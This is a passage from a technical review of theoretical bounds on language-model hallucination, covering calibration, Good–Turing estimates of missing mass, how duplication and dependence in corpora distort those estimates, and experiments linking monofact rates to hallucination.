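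Suppose we correct the model by grouping factoids to which it gives exactly the same probability, then rescaling each group so that its total probability matches the source's. By Pinsker's inequality, this lowers the log-loss by at least 2 × Mis² per document. For a miscalibration of ten percentage points, the guaranteed gain is only 0.02. A model can therefore have a log-loss very close to the minimum and still be miscalibrated enough to weaken the hallucination bound considerably.

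Ramesh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token, for models trained on science articles. The versions trained with differential privacy often had lower perplexity, which normally indicates better prediction, but the version trained without it made a higher share of correct claims on average.

Kalai and Vempala leave open whether some other measure of accuracy could replace calibration. They suggest starting from a 2021 result by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that models sometimes have to memorise training data to be accurate.

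### Innovation instead of missing mass

Calibration matters in the proof because it forces a generator to produce unseen factoids. Das and Srivastava (ICML 2026) therefore start from the unseen output. They say a generator innovates if its innovation rate, g(U), is above zero.

A generator that hallucinates must innovate, because the training text contains no falsehoods. Their Theorem 3.3 proves that the reverse is almost always true. Let K be the largest number of facts in any possible world, and assume regular facts. If g(U) is above zero, then for any training text,

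P(g(H) > 0) ≥ 1 − K/|U|.

Any unseen factoid that the generator might produce is true with probability at most K/|U|, because all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. If such a factoid is false, the generator has a positive hallucination rate.

Calibration and any missing mass together imply innovation. At least one missing fact has positive probability in the source, so the average probability in its group is positive, and a calibrated generator gives every member of the group that average. A calibrated generator therefore almost certainly has a hallucination rate above zero if its training text omits any fact.

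This conclusion does not establish how often the generator hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala note that most language models give every string some positive probability, so they trivially have a positive chance of hallucinating. The useful question is how large that chance is, since one in five and one in a trillion are both positive.

Das and Srivastava answer it with Theorem 4.1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

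g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

On average, at most K/|U| of the unseen output is true, and the rest is false. By Markov's inequality, the true share exceeds K/(δ|U|) with probability at most δ. For a million facts and a trillion unseen factoids, at least 99.99% of the unseen output is false at 99% confidence. If some unseen factoids are up to r times likelier than average to be true, rK replaces K in the bound. With r = 100, at least 99% of the unseen output in this example is still false at the same confidence.

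Theorem 4.1 guarantees nothing once δ falls to K/|U|. For that level of confidence they have Theorem 4.2, which states that with probability at least 1 − K/|U|,

g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1).

The proof uses the argument about scattering or concentrating the unseen output, with K + 1 in place of 101. In the example with a million facts, Theorem 4.1 guarantees with 99.9998% confidence that half of the unseen output is false. Theorem 4.2 raises the confidence to 99.9999% but guarantees only that about a millionth of it is false.

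Neither theorem requires calibration. Under these assumptions, a model that gives up calibration can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it also stops producing anything absent from its training text. Retrieval alone does not change this. Das and Srivastava suggest treating a model and its search tool as one system and counting the documents it can retrieve as observed text. The system can still go beyond those documents and hallucinate. Checking its statements against the world is different, because the result is evidence about which unseen statements are true, and the regular-facts assumption rules out such evidence.

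### The cost of returning to missing mass

A developer can measure g(U) only after training a model. To predict hallucination from the training text alone, Das and Srivastava have to bring back the missing mass. They use the fact that averaging within bins always leaves at least 1/(K + 1) of it on unseen factoids. Subtracting miscalibration gives

g(U) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − Mis.

Combining this with Theorem 4.1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

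g(H) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − Mis.

This bound does not contain n or assume regular probabilities. It holds for every training text, even with bins chosen with knowledge of the truth. But the rate it guarantees is tiny, at most 5 in 10 million for a million facts and a missing mass of 50%. Using Theorem 4.2 instead would reduce that to about 5 in 10 trillion.

Even the larger of these rates disappears if the miscalibration exceeds 5 in 10 million. Estimating miscalibration from a sample of n documents usually involves an error of around 1/√n, so a developer would need trillions of documents to confirm that the miscalibration was low enough.

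The next table compares the bounds at 99% confidence, assuming a calibrated generator, a million training documents, a million facts, a trillion unseen factoids and a missing mass of 50%. It leaves out the error in estimating the missing mass.

| Bound | Assumes regular probabilities | Guaranteed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 1, Kalai and Vempala | Yes | 49.97% |
| Corollary 2, Kalai and Vempala | No | None |
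| Corollary 2 with trimming | No | 49.6% |
| Das and Srivastava, from Theorem 4.1 | No | 0.00005% |

All four assume regular facts. Das and Srivastava say their result recovers Kalai and Vempala's conclusion qualitatively, since hallucination still depends on the missing mass. The table suggests that most of the loss in size is avoidable if the bins depend only on the generator, as they do in the definition of miscalibration. However, the version with trimming holds only for most training texts and could fail for an unusual one that omits a very common fact. Das and Srivastava's bound covers such texts too.

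## Training corpora as samples: duplicates, rewording and dependence

Every estimate of the missing mass so far assumes that the statements in a training text are independent draws from one source. Real text violates this assumption because news sites republish the same report, writers paraphrase one another, and developers delete duplicates before training. Any of these can change the number of singletons without changing the missing mass.

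### What copying and deduplication do to the count

In the sample A A A B B C C D E F, the letters A to F stand for six people's birthdays. Each row of the table after the first makes one change to the text or to how we count it.

| Change | Statements | Singletons | GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Delete every repeat | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Count two wordings of B as different items | 10 | 5 | 50% |
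| Another site copies the statement about D | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Another site copies the whole text | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The missing mass is the same in all five rows because the text always gives the same six birthdays. Deleting every repeat makes each remaining fact a singleton, so the estimate is 100% for any text and carries no information about the missing mass.

A repeated statement belongs in the sample only if it was made independently. If three people independently reported A's birthday, all three statements are draws from the source and the estimate of 30% stands. If one person reported it and two sites copied the report, there are only eight independent statements, A B B C C D E F. Four of them are singletons, so the right estimate is 50%. The corpus has the same counts in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the counts which one applies.

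A developer can deduplicate the training text without invalidating the hallucination bound, because Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1 holds for any training algorithm, and deleting repeats can be the algorithm's first step. The developer then has to compute the monofact rate from the text before deduplication, excluding any copies that were not independent reports. Deduplication does not change the missing mass, but it may raise miscalibration because the shortened text no longer shows which facts the source states often.

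Counting by wording gives the 50% in the third row, which correctly estimates the chance that the next statement will have a new wording. Many new wordings express facts the text already contains, so a calibrated generator can produce them without hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala's factoids are units of meaning, so the count has to merge rewordings of the same fact. Merging too much makes the estimate too low. If two people called John Smith each have their birthday stated once, a program that treats them as one person will count one singleton or none instead of two.

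Deduplicating the corpus or counting rewordings of one fact as separate facts raises the missing-mass estimate, so the lower bound on hallucination can be higher than calibration requires. Unrecognised copies lower the estimate, so the bound is weak but usually still true. Copies also make the sample look larger than it is. If a million documents consist of ten copies each of 100,000 independent originals, the allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence is 2.0 percentage points, rather than the 0.6 that would apply to a million independent documents.

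### Statements that depend on their neighbours

Copies often appear close together, for example when a writer repeats a fact a few sentences later. Suppose each statement has a 50% chance of repeating the one before it and is otherwise a fresh draw from the source. This sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each statement depends on the past only through the statement just before it.

A text of 10,000 such statements contains about 5,000 runs, each made up of one fresh draw and its repeats. If the missing mass after 5,000 fresh draws is 20%, about 1,000 runs contain a birthday that appears in no other run. About half of those runs contain one statement, so the text has about 500 singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore 500/10,000, or 5%, which is a quarter of the true value. The estimate would also be too low for a longer text of the same kind.

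The leave-one-out test fails here because removing one statement often leaves a copy next to it. The windowed estimator in *Just Wing It* also removes the neighbouring statements, then checks whether the statement occurs in the remaining text. With a window of ten statements on each side, a run extends past the window only about 0.1% of the time, and the estimate returns to about 20%. *Just Wing It* proves that the estimator's mean squared error is at most of order T/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. T is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the chain's state is nearly independent of where it started.

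That result covers a single well-behaved chain. Nobody knows the mixing time of the web, and copies of a press release can appear in thousands of unrelated places in a web corpus, far outside any window.

### Facts that are similar but not identical

Merging rewordings is easy when they fall into clear groups, but similar statements don't always form them. Statement a may be close to b, and b close to c, while a and c are far apart. Any grouping of the three then either separates a close pair or joins the distant one.

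The leave-one-out method needs no groups. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, estimates the probability that the next draw will be farther than some distance r from everything in the sample. The estimate is the share of sample points that are farther than r from all the other points. If the sample is a, b, c and d, and every statement except d is within r of at least one other, the estimate is 1/4. When r is so small that only identical items are within r of each other, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

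Maurer proves that the root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n), or about 0.26 percentage points for a million draws. High confidence costs more. For identical items the margin grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ), but Maurer's general guarantee is

|M − GT| ≤ 1/n + √(3/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a million draws at 99% confidence, the margin is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for identical items. At a failure probability of one in a million, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points. Maurer's estimator has an exponential guarantee, but it only limits how far the missing mass can be above the estimate. A lower bound on hallucination needs a limit on how far the missing mass can be below it.

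The proof for identical items does not extend to items that are only close, because the missing mass may no longer stay near its mean. Maurer's example puts nearly all the probability on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a space of very many dimensions, and the rest at the centre. Two random points on the surface are almost always about 1.41 apart. If points count as close when they are within a distance r of each other, and r is between 1 and 1.41, then two random surface points are almost never close, but the centre is close to all of them. The missing mass is therefore nearly 100% if the sample misses the centre and zero if the sample includes it. With the right probability at the centre, each outcome happens half the time.

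In a corpus, a vague statement that resembles every other statement would make the missing mass jump in the same way. The GT estimate still works for the sample in hand because it jumps too, but no estimator can reliably recover the average missing mass over all samples. Maurer also proves exponential bounds that depend on how many sample points can lie close to one common point while staying far from each other. That number is 1 when only identical items count as close and at most 5 in a plane, but it can be huge in high-dimensional spaces.

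Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, extend the method to any rule that turns a sample into an event, such as "the next draw is new". Leave-one-out runs the rule on the sample without one draw and checks whether the event contains that draw. Their error bound depends on the rule's deletion stability γ, the expected probability of the outcomes that enter or leave the event when we delete one draw. The mean squared error is at most

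1/(2n) + 3γ.

For the ordinary missing mass, γ is at most 1/n, so the bound is 3.5/n. The true worst case is about 0.608/n, so the general argument gives a bound nearly six times too large, but with the correct 1/n rate.

The same argument applies to neighbourhoods. Each item x has a fixed set N(x) of items that count as covered once x is in the sample, and the target is the total probability of either the covered or the uncovered items. Deleting a draw uncovers an item only if no other draw covers it. When only one draw covers an item, each of the n draws is equally likely to be that draw, so γ is again at most 1/n.

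Neighbourhoods don't have to be symmetric, so they can include facts that follow from other facts. A report of Alexa's lunch at Salumeria can cover the statement that she has eaten there at some point, but not the other way round. If N(x) contains everything that x implies, the estimator gives the probability that the next statement will not follow from any single statement in the text. Statements that follow only from several reports together still count as uncovered.

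Another target is the probability that the next draw will be in the neighbourhood of an item seen exactly k times, where k is at least 1. With k = 1, this is the chance that the next statement will resemble a monofact. The relevant target for the hallucination bound is instead Maurer's, the chance that the next statement will resemble nothing in the text.

Feldman and colleagues bounded the error for this second kind of target by a multiple of (k + ln n)/n and asked whether the logarithm was necessary. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) proved that it is not. The mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimator is at most 53k/(2n), and for k up to n/2 the worst case is of order √k/n. For 100,000 draws and k = 1, the bound on the typical error falls from 2.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

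Yi also showed that for some sources γ is of order (ln n)/n, so no proof through deletion stability could remove the logarithm. Yi instead bounded how far pairs of leave-one-out tests tend to err together. The worst-case error is already of order √k/n for identical items, so allowing neighbourhoods to overlap increases it by at most a constant factor.

All these results take the neighbourhoods as given, but choosing them is hard for facts. The true statement "Ben was born on 4 May" is closer in wording to the false "Ben was born on 5 May" than to the equivalent "Ben's birthday is the fourth of May". A measure based on wording would therefore count the false date as covered by the true one, and a model could produce hallucinations that the missing mass does not include. The bound's proof requires every hallucination to be an unseen factoid, so the neighbourhoods would have to exclude all falsehoods.

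### Prompts that a filter lets through

A developer may want the missing mass for only part of the source, for example when a model answers only the prompts that pass a filter. If the developer fixed the filter in advance, the estimate is the number of singletons whose prompts pass, divided by n, the total number of examples. Suppose half of 10,000 birthday examples have prompts that pass, and 300 of those are singletons. The chance that the next example passes and gives an unseen birthday is about 3%. Among examples that pass, the chance of an unseen birthday is about 6%.

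Feldman and colleagues consider a filter trained on the same data, and mention a language model that declines some prompts as an example. They write the region's missing mass as the probability of the whole region minus the probability of its seen part. The share of the sample inside the region estimates the first probability, and leave-one-out estimates the second. The difference between these estimates is again the number of singletons inside the region divided by n.

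This estimator fails if the filter memorises the training data and lets through exactly the prompts that the data answers. No unseen birthday can then pass, so the region's missing mass is zero. But every singleton passes, so with 2,000 singletons among 10,000 examples the estimate is 20%.

We might hope to catch such a filter by checking whether the share of prompts it lets through is the same on new data. Feldman and colleagues constructed a rule that passes this check and still breaks the estimator:

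1. The rule compares the singletons' share of the sample, N_1/n, with the Good–Turing estimate of their total probability, 2N_2/n.
2. If the two nearly agree, it selects the singletons. Otherwise it selects nothing.

The comparison ensures that the region's share of the sample is a good estimate of its probability. For a source with n equally likely items, the singletons' share of the sample and their probability are both near 1/e, or 37%, and the rule often selects the singletons as the region. Every item in that region is in the sample, so its missing mass is zero, but the estimator gives 37%.

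The estimator is reliable if the choice of region depends only weakly on the sample. One measure of this dependence is the mutual information I between region and sample, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Feldman and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (I + 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 ready-made filters gives an I of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, which is negligible when n is a million. The memorising filter reveals every item in the sample, so its I can be of the same order as n, in which case the bound is useless.

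Their other guarantee lets the filter depend on the sample in any way, but limits the regions it can choose from. If these regions have VC dimension d, the mean squared error is at most a constant times d ln(en/d)/n. A filter that gives each prompt a score fixed in advance and learns only the cut-off has d = 1. A large neural network can have a VC dimension well above n, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

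The same estimator applies to a classifier that learns a general rule and memorises its exceptions. The classifier makes no errors on the training data, and on new data it errs only on unseen items that the rule gets wrong. The estimate of its error rate on new data is therefore the share of training examples that are singletons and that the rule alone would misclassify. This estimate requires one training run, whereas ordinary leave-one-out would require n, one for each training example.

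If the filter is a known but arbitrary rule, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* that about √d draws are enough for any fixed average error, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is now the number of possible items. For a trillion factoids, √d is a million, while learning the whole distribution would take about a trillion draws.

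The method builds altered samples by copying random draws and shuffling, runs the rule on each, and adjusts an estimate of the whole distribution to fit the results, rather than counting singletons. Its guarantee covers only the average squared error. To be within 1/16 of the truth with a failure probability that shrinks faster than 1/√n, any method needs a number of draws proportional to d, so this approach does not give the very high confidence that Good–Turing offers for a fixed region.

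### Good–Turing against held-out text

These theorems don't show how well the estimate does on ordinary text, where none of their assumptions holds exactly. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Forking*. They were studying why some language models suddenly overfit when trained on the same text again, and needed to know how often a familiar context continues in a new way.

A context here is the last two or three tokens, and a continuation is the token that comes next. The training text had 49.7 million tokens. Yu and colleagues measured the share of 49.1 million positions in a separate part of the corpus where the next token had never followed its context in training. They also estimated this share from the training text alone, separately for contexts of different frequency.

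We can use contexts seen twice to estimate the probability that a context seen once will continue in a new way the next time it appears. Removing one of the two occurrences leaves a context seen once, and the removed continuation counts as new if it differs from the remaining one. The estimate is therefore the share of twice-seen contexts that continued in two different ways.

| Context seen once in training | Good–Turing estimate | New continuations in held-out text |
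|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 69.9% | 79.0% |
| Three tokens | 66.9% | 78.0% |

The estimate followed the decline in novelty well but was too low by roughly a tenth at every frequency up to 1,000. It was 87% to 89% of the measured share for two-token contexts and 86% to 94% for three-token contexts.

A difference between the two parts of the corpus could explain some of the gap, but Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they split the training text itself in two. They note that text does not consist of independent draws. Repetition within a document would produce an error in this direction, as in the Markov chain, although they did not isolate the cause.

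This tests the estimator, not the hallucination bound, because the items are tokens rather than facts and nobody judged whether any output was true. If monofact rates erred in the same direction, the hallucination bound would be too low.

### Monofacts and hallucination in trained models

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in the hallucination bound experimentally, and avoided the problem of copied text by building repetition into the source. They copied each film fact a random number of times, drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and then sampled the training lines at random from the enlarged collection. The samples are independent, so the monofact rate is a proper Good–Turing estimate whatever its value.

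Since miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate in these models, Miao and Kearns also changed miscalibration on its own. They kept the sample fixed and added one to the model's count for each pair of neighbouring items on some lines. The monofact rate is still calculated from the original draws, so it does not change.

With 5,000 training lines, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest at high monofact rates. Giving extra weight to all the lines returned hallucination and miscalibration to their original levels, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

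They repeated the test on language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, which they fine-tuned on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's errors when prompted for a particular fact stayed near their earlier level, but they would have kept falling under ordinary training.

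In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less than the monofact rate but does not guarantee it. The effect of repetition depends on which outputs receive the extra probability.

Miao and Kearns use these results to argue against routinely deduplicating all training data. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they repeated randomly chosen true statements, whereas the duplicates that occur naturally on the web may be false or trivial. They warn that a model could become too likely to bring up the repeated facts, and that heavy repetition might harm its grasp of general rules. They treat the bound as a guide and do not check the inequality itself, because the exact relationship varied with the model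 and the data, so their experiments support the direction of the effect but not the size of the bound.

Das and Srivastava tested the link they had proposed between hallucination and innovation, which is the share of output absent from the training text. They trained models on 2,350 customer reviews of at most 20 words to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They then judged whether each of about 900 generated texts could be a review, and asked four language models the same question. The hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate under all five sets of judgments.

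The experiment counts a text as a hallucination if it could not be a review, so it mostly tests for nonsense. A fluent review of a meal that nobody ate would not count as a hallucination. The comparison also covers only six models, which differ in how many previous words they use. Models that use more previous words copy more of their training text, and that alone would lower both rates. The experiment uses neither singletons nor the missing mass, so it has no bearing on Good–Turing estimation.

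The study of scientific discovery by Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Besides the chemical formulas, they trained models to propose changes to DNA sequences of 200 bases. Because these sequences are rarely identical, they called one a monofact if no other in the training set overlapped with it on more than 150 bases. This is Maurer's count with a particular measure of distance. In both fields, and with models from OpenAI and Google, a higher monofact rate led to more correct new answers.

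Training sets with more monofacts may lead to more correct new formulas simply because they are more varied. One experiment tested this with sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of chemical elements and differed only in how many combinations appeared once. Correct new formulas still became more common as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 40%.

Repetition weakened the effect here too. When the models trained for three or five passes over the same examples instead of one, the number of correct new formulas no longer rose with the monofact rate. Their calibration error now rose with the monofact rate, which is consistent with a bound that subtracts miscalibration.

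The experiments used examples chosen to reach each monofact rate rather than drawn at random. A set built to contain no singletons has a Good–Turing estimate of zero, however many materials it leaves out. The results are evidence that training on rarely repeated examples makes a model more likely to produce new answers, both right and wrong. The experiments do not test whether singletons measure the missing mass, or whether the hallucination rate stays above the bound.

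### Good–Turing on a model's own output

Some researchers apply Good–Turing methods to a sample of a model's answers instead of its training text. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times for 20 theorems, discarded answers they could not verify, and merged names such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem". ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and a smoothed Good–Turing estimator gave a total of 1,189. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing mass from about ten answers to a single question to measure how varied the model's answers are, which helps to detect wrong ones. They replace the plain Good–Turing estimate because it fails in such small samples, for instance when all ten answers differ. In both papers the missing mass is the chance that the model's next answer will be one it has not yet given. It can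 be zero for a model that repeats the same false birthday every time, and it does not measure how many birthdays the training text left out.
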